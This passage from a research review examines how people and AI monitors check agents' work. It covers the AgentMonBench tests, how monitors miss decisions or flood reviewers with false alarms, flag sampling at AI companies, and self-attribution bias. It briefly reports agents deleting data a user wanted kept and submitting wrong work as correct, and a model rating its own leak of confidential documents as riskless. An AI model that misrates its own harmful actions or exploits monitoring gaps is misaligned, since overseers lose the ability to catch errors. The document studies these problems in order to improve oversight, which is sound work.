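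In the main experiment, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions over several weeks. For each one, they gave a first estimate, read an answer with reasoning from the stronger model GPT-4, and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". It was right on 36 of the 48 questions. Half of the participants also received six questions that GPT-4 had generated to help them check its answer.

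The lists didn't help, since people who had them got 73% of the questions right and people without them got 74%. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing any AI answer, also averaged 73%. Two of the ten outscored all 106 participants in the main groups, but two others did worse than almost everyone. Ten people are too few to show that seeing the AI's answer made participants less accurate.

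The most worrying result is that people in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong. This also happened in a second round that paid an extra $15 for each correct answer. One participant found nothing that "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and so concluded that the AI was correct.

Some increase in confidence is reasonable when a search finds no problem. Suppose an answer has a 75% chance of being right, and that research turns up a contradiction for 30% of wrong answers and 5% of right ones. After a search that finds nothing, the chance that the answer is right is

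0.75 × 0.95 / (0.75 × 0.95 + 0.25 × 0.70) = 80%.

Moving much further than this is a mistake. The same participant added, "I really could have answered that the answer is 100% A." On average, people became more confident in right answers than in wrong ones, so their research helped somewhat, but not enough for them to reject most of the errors.

The suggested questions may have contributed to the problem. Law, surgery and language experts judged that only 39% of the questions attached to wrong answers were likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. In one Lojban example, the two translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" differed by one word. GPT-4 sensibly suggested looking up both words first, but it also suggested checking the translation of "At the funeral, I", which was identical in both options. Confirming that part could make the AI's answer look more reliable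 without giving any reason to prefer it. A reviewer who asks a model what to check in a diff runs the same risk.

Recchia and colleagues stress that stronger methods or more expert judges might do better. Most code reviewers know far more about programming than these freelancers knew about surgery, and they can also run the code. They are most like the freelancers when they review code in an unfamiliar part of a program or in a language they rarely use.

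### Explanations that give people something to check

Three other experiments compared what people did with and without AI help. Palod and colleagues gave people science and mathematics questions that were too hard for most of them. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) had people judge whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were accurate.

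| Task | What people saw | Judged correctly when the AI was wrong | Judged correctly when the AI was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | The answer only | 46% | 60% |
| Science questions | An argument that the answer is right | 42% | 74% |
| Science questions | Arguments for and against the answer | 53% | 68% |
| LSAT questions | The answer only | 28% | 63% |
| LSAT questions | The answer with a model's explanation | 48% | 89% |
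| Fact-checking | No help | 62% | 71% |
| Fact-checking | Search results and quotations | 64% | 79% |

Results can be compared within each task but not between tasks, because the tasks differ too much. Explanations did best on the LSAT questions, where a model's explanation helped people both accept right answers and correct wrong ones. Total accuracy rose from 48.5% to 72.5%, well above the 60% implied for the AI alone, although people still failed to correct more than half of the errors. Explanations by human experts helped much less.

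The LSAT explanations may have worked so well because an LSAT question usually contains everything needed to answer it, so a reader can compare each step of the explanation with the text. By contrast, someone who has never studied the relevant physics cannot check a step in a physics solution. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) summarises an argument by Fok and Weld that explanations rarely improve joint performance because they do not help people verify the answer. The LSAT result fits that argument if these explanations did help people verify the answer.

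*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) examined when people bother to check an AI's answer against its explanation. Jain and colleagues review research that treats overreliance as partly a trade-off, in which people weigh the work of checking against its likely benefit. On that view, an explanation of a code change helps if it makes checking easier, for example by pointing to the two lines where the units differ, but an explanation that only makes the change sound sensible gives people a reason to skip the check.

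With the science questions, an argument for the answer made people accept more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. People who also saw the case against the answer accepted fewer right answers than those who saw only the argument for it. Compared with people who saw no explanation, they accepted more right answers and seven fewer wrong answers out of 96, though the difference in wrong answers could easily be chance. In the fact-checking study, Jain and colleagues showed people two full analyses that argued for opposite verdicts, which neither helped nor harmed them. Together with the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, this suggests that adding the case against an answer is promising but unproven. A reviewer can ask for it by adding one sentence to the request, such as "give the strongest reason not to merge this change".

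Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested the widest range of help. They took the 280 sentences on which an AI fact-checker was least confident and showed different groups different parts of its output. People who saw its reasoning and verdict were 86% accurate on sentences the AI had judged correctly. On sentences it had judged wrongly, they did significantly worse than people with no help, despite repeated warnings that the AI could be mistaken. Showing only the search results and quotations helped when the AI was right and did no harm when it was wrong. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the danger that a rater who is "spoon-fed" a persuasive explanation will always defer.

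In a later round, after practice, the pool of raters judged 83% of all the sentences correctly without help, up from 75%. The quoted evidence no longer made a significant difference, and the full output with verdicts and confidence scores now made people less accurate. An experienced reviewer may therefore need a different kind of help from a beginner, or none.

In code review, the equivalent of a quotation is a relevant line of code or the output of a test run. A model could report that when 40 was entered in the form, the program sent "40" to a card company that counts in cents, and let the reviewer decide whether the code is correct. The reviewer still has to look at the evidence, though, and *Show me the evidence* (2026), another fact-checking study, notes that few people in earlier experiments opened the sources behind an AI's answer.

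### The author's explanation and another model's

The explanation of a change can come from the agent that made it or from a model that hasn't seen it before. The original agent may have useful information from its conversation with the user, such as an instruction to keep the delivery charge, but it is also likely to repeat the assumption that caused a fault. If it wrote the code as if payments/card took amounts in dollars, its explanation and quiz will probably contain the same error. A new model has to work out the unit from the code, so it may notice the mismatch, but it can only guess at the reasons for a choice. It therefore makes sense to ask the original agent about the user's instructions and a new model about how the code behaves.

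In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, DeepSeek R1 answered the science questions and another model, DeepSeek V3, wrote arguments for R1's answers. People accepted 54% of the wrong answers when they saw R1's reasoning and 58% when they saw V3's argument. The two texts also differed in form and purpose, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of who wrote them. But it suggests that a second model offers no protection if its only task is to justify the first model's answer.

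Although V3 had played no part in producing the answers, people also rated its arguments as helpful 83% of the time for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, compared with 56.5% for R1's reasoning.

### How much human attention open-source AI code gets

A quiz that a model writes and grades is useful to the person who takes it but proves little to anyone else. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, want outside experts to test the people who approve AI-written work at the leading AI companies, where AI now writes at least 75% of new code. They worry that staff will otherwise approve changes nobody understands to future AI systems.

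One study examined whether human attention is falling in the open-source AI projects of 224 organisations on GitHub. It compared early 2024, before coding agents were common, with the nine months to June 2026, and covered 54,000 to 162,000 merged pull requests per quarter.

| Who submitted the pull request | Share with a human review | Reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary accounts, no detected AI use | About 80%, the same as in early 2024 | Down to 46% of the early 2024 rate |
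| Ordinary accounts, detected AI use | Typically about 8 points lower | Down to 36% of the early 2024 rate |
| 42 accounts that used automation to submit very large numbers | Below 30%, down from about 50% | Much lower, with line comments on only 3–7% of pull requests |

Review rates fell mostly among the 42 very busy accounts, and the fall was smaller, to about 40%, in projects that were active throughout. The gap between ordinary pull requests with and without AI also disappears when every contributor counts equally. Comments per line fell everywhere, but the median regular contributor submitted 2.8 times as much code as in early 2024. With 36% to 46% as many comments per line, that makes roughly 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments in total, though this calculation mixes a median with totals. People seem to be giving about as much attention as before but spreading it over far more code, much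 like the reviewers at the company with the doubling target.

The split between the first two groups is also uncertain. Bodkin and colleagues detected AI use in only 17% of pull requests by the end and treat that figure as a minimum, so the first group probably contains a lot of AI-written code. That may be why its comment rate fell almost as far.

### Examining the people who approve the work

In a comprehension audit, independent experts choose a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a company trains its models, and study it for days. They then question the responsible staff for up to about 90 minutes, at short notice so that nobody has time to cram. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For every important part, at least one person must be able to explain what it does, why the team built it that way and how it can fail. Nobody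 has to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, because researchers often cannot.

If the team fails, the company has to pause any release that depends on the work until the team fills the gap. Repeated failures lead to wider restrictions. The company does not punish individuals, and Bodkin and colleagues hope this will keep the audits from being used to blame staff for their superiors' decisions.

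An oral examination can test understanding better than a multiple-choice quiz, because examiners can follow up. If a refund team correctly explains that the form sends an amount to the card company, an examiner can ask what unit the amount is in and find out whether anyone checked. But the audit tests only understanding. Bodkin and colleagues say explicitly that an error of scientific judgement does not count as a failure, so a team can pass with a wrong conclusion.

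The auditors can examine only a sample. If a share f of a company's work would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits find at least one failure is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If 10% would fail, 22 audits give a 90% chance. These figures assume that auditors recognise every gap they encounter. If they miss half of them, they need 45 audits for the same 90% chance at the 10% failure rate. Such sampling can reveal that a company has widely stopped understanding its own work, but it will almost certainly miss any particular bad change.

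Bodkin and colleagues estimate that the proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of company staff's time, excluding the auditors' initial training. That is roughly 52 hours per audit, most of it preparation by people with scarce skills. For an AI company, 150 staff hours over three months is very little, but finding enough independent auditors would be harder. A company under commercial pressure might also weaken the rules. Bodkin and colleagues acknowledge that a pilot that found no gaps in the staff's understanding would be hard to interpret, because there might be no gaps or the audits might be unable to detect them.

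Explanation pages with quizzes take less time per use, but people would need them far more often. At the company with the doubling target, active developers opened about 44 pull requests a month. If reading the page and passing the quiz took 15 minutes, each developer would spend 11 hours a month on their own changes, and reviewers would spend about another 11 hours on them. Nobody has measured how many bugs people would catch this way.

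Bodkin and colleagues designed their audits for AI companies and leave ordinary software to later research. A small firm could borrow the idea for code where mistakes are expensive. Before anyone merges a change to the shop's payment code, a colleague could spend ten minutes asking its author to trace a $40 refund through it without an AI's help and say what number the card company receives.

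## Models that pick out the decisions a person should check

Spending ten minutes on questions is reasonable for a change to payment code, but no team has time to do that for every change. Experienced users already check agents' work selectively. According to usage data that Wu and colleagues cite, they turn on automatic approval in Anthropic's coding agent more often than newer users, but also interrupt the agent more often. They can only interrupt it while they are watching. Another approach is to have a model read the whole record afterwards and point out the few choices a person should check.

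Researchers call a model in this role a monitor. It should flag decisions that affect the user's goals or the meaning of the results and that the user has not approved, including decisions that may turn out to be right. For the refund feature, a good monitor might report that the agent's code withholds the delivery charge from partial refunds, so customers will get back less than they may expect. It would also link to the relevant lines and recommend that someone confirm this is the shop's policy.

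### Three tests for monitors

Sun and colleagues built AgentMonBench to measure how well models do this in software work. It has three parts, each with 100 examples.

For the part called SpecGAP, the researchers took documents that describe what a program should do and deleted a few requirements from each, 484 in all, without changing the code. The monitor has to find important behaviour in the code that the document no longer mentions. One deleted requirement specified how a program that compares AI models should score unanswered questions. Suppose model A answers 60 of 100 questions and gets 50 right, while model B answers all 100 and gets 55 right. B wins 55% to 50% if the program counts unanswered questions as wrong, but A wins 83% to 55% if the program ignores them. An agent working from the incomplete document would have to pick a rule, and the user might never learn that it had made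 a choice.

In SilentSwap, the document is complete, but the code departs from it in five places per program, for 500 changes in total. One is the switch from exact matching to similarity of meaning described earlier. Sun and colleagues kept a change only if the project's existing tests passed both with and without it, so those tests can't help a monitor find it. They also required a new test, written for the affected behaviour, to pass without the change and fail with it.

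FeedbackTrace uses 100 real sessions in which a user objected to something the agent had done. The researchers cut each record just before the objection and asked the monitor which decision the user most needed to confirm. In one example, the agent was cleaning up after a session and deleted saved data the user had wanted to keep. These records average about 54,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), or very roughly 40,000 words.

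FeedbackTrace is the most realistic of the three because it uses real objections, but this also means it includes only decisions that users noticed without a monitor's help. A monitor would be most useful for the decisions users miss. The monitors also had information they would lack in ordinary use, namely that each SilentSwap program contained exactly five changes and that each FeedbackTrace session contained a decision worth raising.

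### How the behaviour graph works

Sun and colleagues also propose a way to help monitors, the Evidence-Grounded Behavior Graph. A program builds the graph by fixed rules, without calling a model, so the method works with any monitor and needs no extra training. The program can start from a project's code or the record of an agent's session.

| Step | In a project's code | In an agent's record |
|---|---|---|
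| Cut the material into pieces and note where each came from | Single statements, with file and line number | Paragraphs the agent wrote, and each tool call with its result |
| Group the pieces into behaviours | A condition, the operations that follow and their result | A user's request, the agent's actions and its reply |
| Group the behaviours into larger units | The function (named block of code) they belong to | The task they belong to |
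| Link the units | One function calls another or passes data to it | One task refers to an earlier one, or follows it |

The full graph of a large project would be as hard to read as the project itself, so the program shows the monitor only the relevant part. It ranks the files, with those named in the task document at the top, and the monitor chooses which to open. Within those files, the functions named in the document become starting points. The program adds every function one link away from a starting point and displays the resulting clusters next to the matching passages of the document and the original code. The monitor then compares the code with the document and reports what it finds, citing lines.

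The program leaves out much less of an agent's record. It keeps nearly everything but groups it by task, so that a request, the steps taken to fulfil it and the agent's claim about the result appear together even if other work came in between.

In the refund example, the document would probably name the refund form, so the form's code in api/refunds would become a starting point. The view would also include payments/card, which receives the amount, because the two are linked. A monitor would see the dollars and the cents together, but it would still have to detect the mismatch itself because the graph contains no information about units. The monthly sales report uses the order records, not the refund form, so it is at least two links from the starting point and would stay out of view unless the document mentioned it or the monitor searched for it. Sun and colleagues extended the view to two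 and three links, but this did not consistently raise the scores.

### Results with and without the graph

All scores run from 0 to 1. For the deleted requirements, two judge models gave each of the monitor's findings 1 point if it covered the main content of a deleted requirement, half a point if it covered part of it and otherwise nothing. The score is an F1 calculated from these points. For example, if a document has five deleted requirements and the monitor reports eight findings, three fully right and one partly right, the monitor gets 3.5 points. Its precision is 3.5 / 8 = 0.44, its recall is 3.5 / 5 = 0.70 and its F1 is 0.54.

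SilentSwap has separate scores for finding a change and for understanding it. The location score measures how far the lines that the monitor names overlap with the lines that changed, and is zero if the monitor names the wrong file or function. The understanding score for a program is 1 if the monitor correctly describes all five changes, 0.5 if it describes four, and 0 if it describes three or fewer.

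For the real sessions, the judges gave the monitor 1 point if it identified the same decision as the reference answer, the decision's consequence, and what the user should confirm. They gave half a point for a partial match. The table shows each model's average score, first without the graph and then with it.

| Monitor | Deleted requirements (F1) | Changed code: location | Changed code: understanding | Real sessions: decision |
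|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.27 → 0.29 | 0.46 → 0.49 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.28 → 0.39 | 0.42 → 0.62 | 0.58 → 0.60 | 0.51 → 0.51 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.46 → 0.51 | 0.46 → 0.67 | 0.60 → 0.60 | 0.48 → 0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.33 → 0.33 | 0.29 → 0.43 | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.38 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0.38 → 0.37 | 0.26 → 0.49 | 0.13 → 0.16 | 0.42 → 0.48 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.12 → 0.22 | 0.29 → 0.41 | 0.14 → 0.16 | 0.26 → 0.28 |
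| Kimi K3 | 0.49 → 0.56 | 0.56 → 0.68 | 0.69 → 0.73 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.48 → 0.53 | 0.56 → 0.71 | 0.68 → 0.71 | 0.44 → 0.52 |

The graph helped every model locate changed code, often by a lot, but helped much less with understanding it. GPT-5.6 Sol's location score rose by 0.21, but it described the changes no better than before. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did slightly worse on deleted requirements with the graph. In the real sessions, GPT-5.6 Terra did slightly worse at naming the decision and also chose weaker evidence for it. Several of the gains in these sessions are small enough to be chance, since a difference of 0.02 over 100 sessions is two sessions.

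Showing a model how the code is linked is not enough by itself. RepoGraph, an existing method, also shows a model each function with its neighbours, but seven of the eight models were worse at finding deleted requirements with it than when they searched the files directly. Sun and colleagues adapted RepoGraph themselves, so its inventors might have got better results with it. The team also tested three models with parts of their own method removed. Removing the step that matches files and passages to the task document caused the largest drop in how well the models located changed code. Much of the method's benefit for that task seems to come from putting the requirement and the code side by side.

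The monitors did worse on longer records. Without the graph, three of the models cited at least one correct piece of evidence 67% of the time in the shortest third of the real sessions and 42% of the time in the longest third. The graph raised the figure for the longest third to 53%.

### What the best monitors missed

Sun and colleagues counted the misses of three models that used the graph, including the top scorer on each part. According to one of the two judges, Kimi K3 failed to fully identify 258 of the 484 deleted requirements (53%). GLM-5.3 failed to locate 111 of the 500 code changes (22%). GLM-5.3 also failed to fully identify the decision in 55 of the 100 real sessions, although its average score implies that about 24 of those answers were partly right. The second judge counted 66 failures in the real sessions.

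In most of these misses, the monitors had the relevant evidence in view but did not recognise what mattered in it. This was true of 196 of Kimi K3's 258 misses, 77 of the 111 code changes that GLM-5.3 failed to locate, and all 55 of GLM-5.3's real sessions. A better search could therefore prevent at most about a quarter of Kimi K3's misses, just under a third of GLM-5.3's misses in the changed code and none of its misses in the real sessions. When the monitors did spot a missing requirement, the best of them nearly always asked a question that would settle it, scoring about 0.95 out of 1 for question quality.

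These numbers probably understate what monitors can do. Six of the eight models ran with reasoning off and two with it set to low, and OpenAI has since released a successor to GPT-5.6 Sol. Longer reasoning might help most with the misses where the model already has the evidence, but Sun and colleagues did not test this.

### Five research tasks

These scores don't measure whether a monitor helps a person. Sun and colleagues came closest to testing this when they gave OpenAI's coding agent Codex five research tasks, with and without a review system built on the graph. The system has the agent check for unclear goals before it carries out a plan, and for departures from the plan and unsupported conclusions before it reports. This timing fits an argument in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) that someone has to assess an agent's actions during the run because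 some are hard or impossible to undo.

In one task, Codex had to choose the best settings for a program that sorts items into categories. One option added 80 training examples and raised correct answers from 86 to 90 out of 120. Without the review system, Codex chose that option and reported the gain. With the system, Codex traced the new examples to their source and found that eight were altered copies of test items, so the program had in effect been trained on some of the test questions. Codex told the user and kept the original settings.

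Another task had no clear goal. One setting was 70% accurate and found every item the program was looking for, while the other was 80% accurate but found only a third of them. Without the system, Codex chose the more accurate setting and explained its assumption afterwards. With the system, Codex asked first, and the user chose accuracy. The question probably did not change the result, but a user screening for a disease would have chosen the other setting.

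In all five tasks, Codex raised the important issue before acting on it or reporting its result when it had the review system, but not when it worked without it. The evidence is thin. Codex did each task once with the system and once without, and the researchers had chosen tasks with known traps. The system also gives the agent checklists on matters such as where data came from and whether a comparison is fair. Nobody ran Codex with the checklists but without the graph, so the checklists alone may account for the difference. The researchers studied only the saved records of the runs and did not measure whether people given these warnings understood them, made better decisions or saved time.

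### Too few flags or too many

If people read only what a monitor flags, nobody reads the decisions it misses. The same risk applies to HANSEL, which left out one in seven of the web pages a person needed. A monitor that flags nearly everything avoids such misses but leaves people with nearly as much to read as before.

To measure false alarms, Sun and colleagues combined 50 of the real sessions with 50 in which nothing needed the user's attention. They then tested how well three monitors could identify the sessions containing a decision worth raising. The first two columns of figures below give the results with the graph. The last two apply those rates to a hypothetical week in which a team's agents run 1,000 sessions, 50 of which contain such a decision.

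| Monitor | Flagged when something needed attention | Flagged when nothing did | Decisions missed, out of 50 | Sessions to read, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 94% | 84% | 3 | 845 |
| Kimi K3 | 58% | 30% | 21 | 314 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54% | 16% | 23 | 179 |

GPT-5.6 Luna flags almost everything, so it misses very few of the decisions a person should check. GLM-5.3 cuts the reading by four fifths but misses nearly half of those decisions, and most of its flags in the invented week are false alarms. In the test, where half of the sessions needed attention, 77% of its flags were justified. Only 5% of sessions need attention in the invented week, so 27 of its 179 flags, or 15%, are justified. Any monitor's flags become less reliable as the decisions it looks for become rarer.

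The graph's most useful effect may be on false alarms. Without it, GLM-5.3 flagged 46% of the sessions that needed attention and 36% of those that did not. In the invented week, that would mean 365 sessions to read and 27 missed decisions. With the graph, a person would read half as many sessions and miss four fewer decisions. But in the SilentSwap version of this test, Luna's false-alarm rate rose from 52% to 58% with the graph.

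Which monitor is better depends on how much harm a missed decision could do. If each session takes ten minutes to check, checking GLM-5.3's flags takes 30 hours a week and checking Luna's takes 141. Luna catches 20 more decisions, at an average of about five and a half extra hours of checking for each. That time is well spent if the decision could cause thousands of customers to be paid twice, but not if it concerns the wording of an internal help page. A single threshold for all work will therefore be wrong for much of it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends sorting actions by risk first, so that automatic rules handle those that are harmless and reversible while people see those that are irreversible, unfamiliar or far-reaching.

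This calculation also assumes that people recognise the problem in every session they open. The test scored only whether the monitor flagged a session, so a flag might point at the wrong decision in the right session. A reader who finds nothing in 85 out of 100 flags may stop checking carefully, as seems to happen with permission requests. *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026) lists as an open question how much an agent can bring to people's attention before their judgement suffers. Misses do further harm if people take the lack of a flag as a sign that a session is safe. The green ticks in the checklist that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested may have given similar false reassurance to people who accepted wrong answers.

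### Selection at AI companies

The largest AI companies already flag far more work than people could read. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 records of agents' work a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people review about 50 of the flagged records. At OpenAI, monitors pass on between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal coding agents' runs for review.

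When people read only one flag in 2,000, whether they see the serious cases depends mostly on how the company picks which flags they read. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 records flagged each week are serious. If staff chose 50 a week at random, they would open a serious one about once every 20 weeks. Companies often have AI agents go through the flags first, which should do much better than chance, but a record then has to pass two automatic selections before a person sees it. If each selection lets through 80% of the serious cases it receives, people see at most 64% of them.

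METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an investigation in which a model selected evidence for people to review. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, was examining the behaviour of about 1,200 OpenAI agents in a security incident. Three investigators had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them very long and many with millions of tokens. They had GPT-5.6 Sol search all the transcripts twelve times, each time for a different kind of behaviour. The model listed the most relevant entries, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then read the top-rated entries and a random sample of the rest and wrote reports, and the investigators spot-checked passages by hand. The reports ran to well over a thousand pages, and the investigators had no time to read much of the analysis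 from three of the twelve searches. One search found 96 cases of the behaviour it targeted but missed several that the investigators found in other ways. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose record it was reading, which made some actions look more innocent than they were. METR expects that some errors remain, but says the investigation would have been impossible in the time without AI.

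A team can estimate how much its own monitor misses by planting known errors in the sessions it checks and counting how many it flags. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests the same test for human reviewers. SilentSwap's changes are a good model for the errors because the existing tests do not detect them. Planted errors only resemble mistakes that somebody has thought of, so it also makes sense to read a few sessions that the monitor did not flag. In the invented week, GLM-5.3 leaves 821 sessions unflagged, 23 of which contain a decision that someone should have seen. Reading 50 of the 821 at random would take about eight hours and have about a three in four chance of finding at least one such decision, provided the reader recognises it.

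## Review by the same model and by a different one

Most AI review is simpler than the monitors Sun and colleagues tested. A programmer asks the agent to check its own change, or gives the change to a second model and asks whether it is ready to merge. Newman and colleagues recommend several rounds of AI review before a person sees the code. The extra rounds help only if a reviewer catches mistakes that the agent and earlier reviewers missed.

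### Rating one's own patch

A language model receives a conversation as one long text, with markers showing which parts the user wrote and which the model wrote. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model judges the same work differently depending on where in the conversation it appears. Ten models rated code changes and other actions in three formats. In the baseline format, the work arrived in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the second, it appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the third, the model did the work and rated it in the same reply.

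One test used bugs reported in real software projects, chosen because a weaker model had failed to fix them. The model wrote a patch for each bug and rated how likely the patch was to be correct on a ten-point scale. A patch counted as correct if it passed the project's tests. Khullar and colleagues used a statistic called AUROC to measure how well the ratings separated correct patches from incorrect ones. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen passing patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, with ties counting as half. Perfect ratings would score 1, and random ratings would score about 0.5.

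Suppose a model rates two passing patches 9 and 7, and two failing patches 5 and 3. Both passing patches are rated higher than both failing ones, so the AUROC is 1. If the model rates every patch one point higher, the order stays the same and the AUROC is still 1. But if it adds three points to the failing patches alone, their ratings become 8 and 6. The passing patch rated 7 is now below the failing one rated 8, so only three of the four pairs of passing and failing patches are in the right order, and the AUROC falls to 0.75.

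In the experiment, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier reply and 0.89 when the model rated it in the same reply. This means that, out of every hundred pairs of a passing and a failing patch, the model put about one in the wrong order in the first case, eight in the second and eleven in the third. Much as in the example, the AUROC fell because ratings of failing patches rose more than ratings of passing ones.

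The bias sometimes had larger effects. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve insecure code that they had written after following hidden malicious instructions. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked them itself. Shifts in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. The bias appeared in every model, though not in every test, and letting models reason for longer did not consistently reduce it.

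### Why a new conversation helps

Telling a model who wrote the code made little difference to its risk ratings. When the code was in the user's message, each model's average ratings typically stayed within half a point of each other, whether the message attributed the code to that model, to another model, or to no one.

A plausible explanation is that a sentence about authorship only adds a fact about a patch the user has submitted, while a patch in the model's own reply is part of its earlier output, and developers train models to behave consistently over a conversation. Khullar and colleagues suggest that this consistency distorts the judgement, though they leave the exact mechanism to later research. Position in the conversation was not enough by itself either. When they presented another model's code as the judge's own earlier reply, the AUROC stayed at 0.99, so the judge apparently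 also has to recognise the code as something it would have written.

Starting a new conversation is a simple remedy because the model has no earlier answer there to be consistent with. Some developers avoid it because a follow-up question in the old conversation is cheaper to run. They may also not notice the loss if they test the self-reviewer on a fixed collection of other models' patches, where it scores 0.99, and then use it on the model's own patches, where it scores 0.89.

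These were short tasks with simple instructions, and the effect may be larger or smaller after hours of work. The 0.99 is also weak evidence of how well models review code in general. The models wrote each patch in a single attempt, so many of the failing patches were probably easy to spot.

Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, used much harder cases, in which an agent had submitted a finished job as correct but hidden tests showed it was wrong. They paired each of these with a correct version of the same job by the same agent. Ten current models each reviewed 2,180 versions without knowing who had written them. Seven accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong versions. The other three, all from OpenAI, were stricter but rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Overall, the reviewers were right 53% of the time. Reviewers that can run the code may do better,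 but in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026), three Claude models with that ability still accepted at least 45% of wrong patches that had passed the usual tests.

### The value of a second reviewer

Most pairs of reviewers have partly correlated misses. A short derivation gives the share of defects that both reviewers miss.

For each defect, let M₁ be 1 if the first reviewer misses it and 0 otherwise, and define M₂ in the same way for the second. The average of M₁ is the first reviewer's miss rate, m₁, and the average of M₁ × M₂ is the share of defects that both miss. The covariance of the two is

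covariance = share missed by both − m₁m₂,

which is the amount by which their misses overlap beyond chance. The correlation r is the covariance divided by the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of a quantity that is always 0 or 1 is √(m(1 − m)). Rearranging gives

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + r × √(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂)).

If each reviewer misses 20% of defects, this comes to 0.04 + 0.16r.

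| Correlation of their misses | Missed by both | Caught by the second, of every 20 the first missed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 16 |
| 0.25 | 8% | 12 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 8 |
| 1 | 20% | 0 |

Even a modest correlation is expensive. At 0.25, twice as many defects get past both reviewers as at zero.

Two reviewers that share no training or habits can still have correlated misses, because some defects are harder to find than others. Suppose half of the defects are easy and each reviewer misses 10% of them, while the other half are hard and each misses 70%. Suppose also that the reviewers' misses are independent within each group. Each reviewer then misses 40% of all defects. Both miss 1% of the easy defects and 49% of the hard ones, or 25% overall, compared with 16% if their misses were independent across all defects. This corresponds to a correlation of 0.375. Choosing a less similar reviewer would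 not remove this overlap unless that reviewer found different defects hard.

The formula also shows that a second reviewer's skill can matter more than how different it is from the first. Suppose the first reviewer misses 40% of defects. A second reviewer that also misses 40%, with a correlation of 0.5, lowers the joint miss rate to 28%. With a second reviewer that has a correlation of only 0.2 but misses 60% of defects by itself, the joint miss rate is 29%, so the lower correlation doesn't make up for the lower skill. With one that misses 30%, the joint miss rate is 23%, even at a correlation of 0.5.

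Using different models cannot make up for very weak reviewers. If each reviewer accepts 80% of wrong code, as the lenient models in Cuadron and Gupta's experiment roughly did, two fully independent reviewers would both accept 64% of it, and five would all accept 33%. Each added reviewer also brings false alarms. If two independent reviewers each wrongly object to 10% of good changes, at least one of them will object to 19%.

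### Song's experiment with planted errors

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews directly. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 pieces of work in Korean: ten short programs, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. Song then planted five errors in each piece, such as a false fact, a contradiction or a missing function, for a total of 150. Claude, OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the work. Song varied what the reviewers saw, creating ten conditions, and ran each condition three times on every piece, for 900 review sessions.

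The main comparison used reviewers that saw only the finished work, in a new session.

| Reviews | Planted errors found, out of 150 |
|---|---|
| One by Claude | 56 (37.3%) |
| One by GPT-5.4 | 64 (42.7%) |
| Two by Claude | 64 (42.7%) |
| One by Claude and one by GPT-5.4 | 85 (56.7%) |
| The same two and one by Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 (58.0%) |

One Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 21 more errors than the two Claude reviews, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Claude and GPT-5.4 found 35 errors in common and both missed 65.

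Claude missed 62.7% of the errors and GPT-5.4 missed 57.3%. If their misses had been independent, both would have missed the same 35.9%, or about 54 errors. They both missed 43.3%, which the formula converts to a correlation of about 0.31. The second model helped a good deal, but its misses were far from independent of the first model's.

It is also unclear whether GPT-5.4 helped because it was a different model or because it was a better one. One review by GPT-5.4 found as many errors as two by Claude. To separate the two explanations, Song compared the mixed pair with two GPT-5.4 reviews on the 29 of 30 pieces where this was possible. The mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a difference of about four percentage points that could easily be chance. Being a different model was not enough for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lightweight outside model, which scored no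 higher on F1 than Claude did when it reviewed its own work in a new session.

The type of work may matter too. Given the same instructions, Claude had a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 on programs (40.7% against 29.8%) but a lower one on tutorials (24.5% against 40.7%). Song did not test these differences for significance. If they are real, an outside reviewer is less valuable for code than the overall result suggests.

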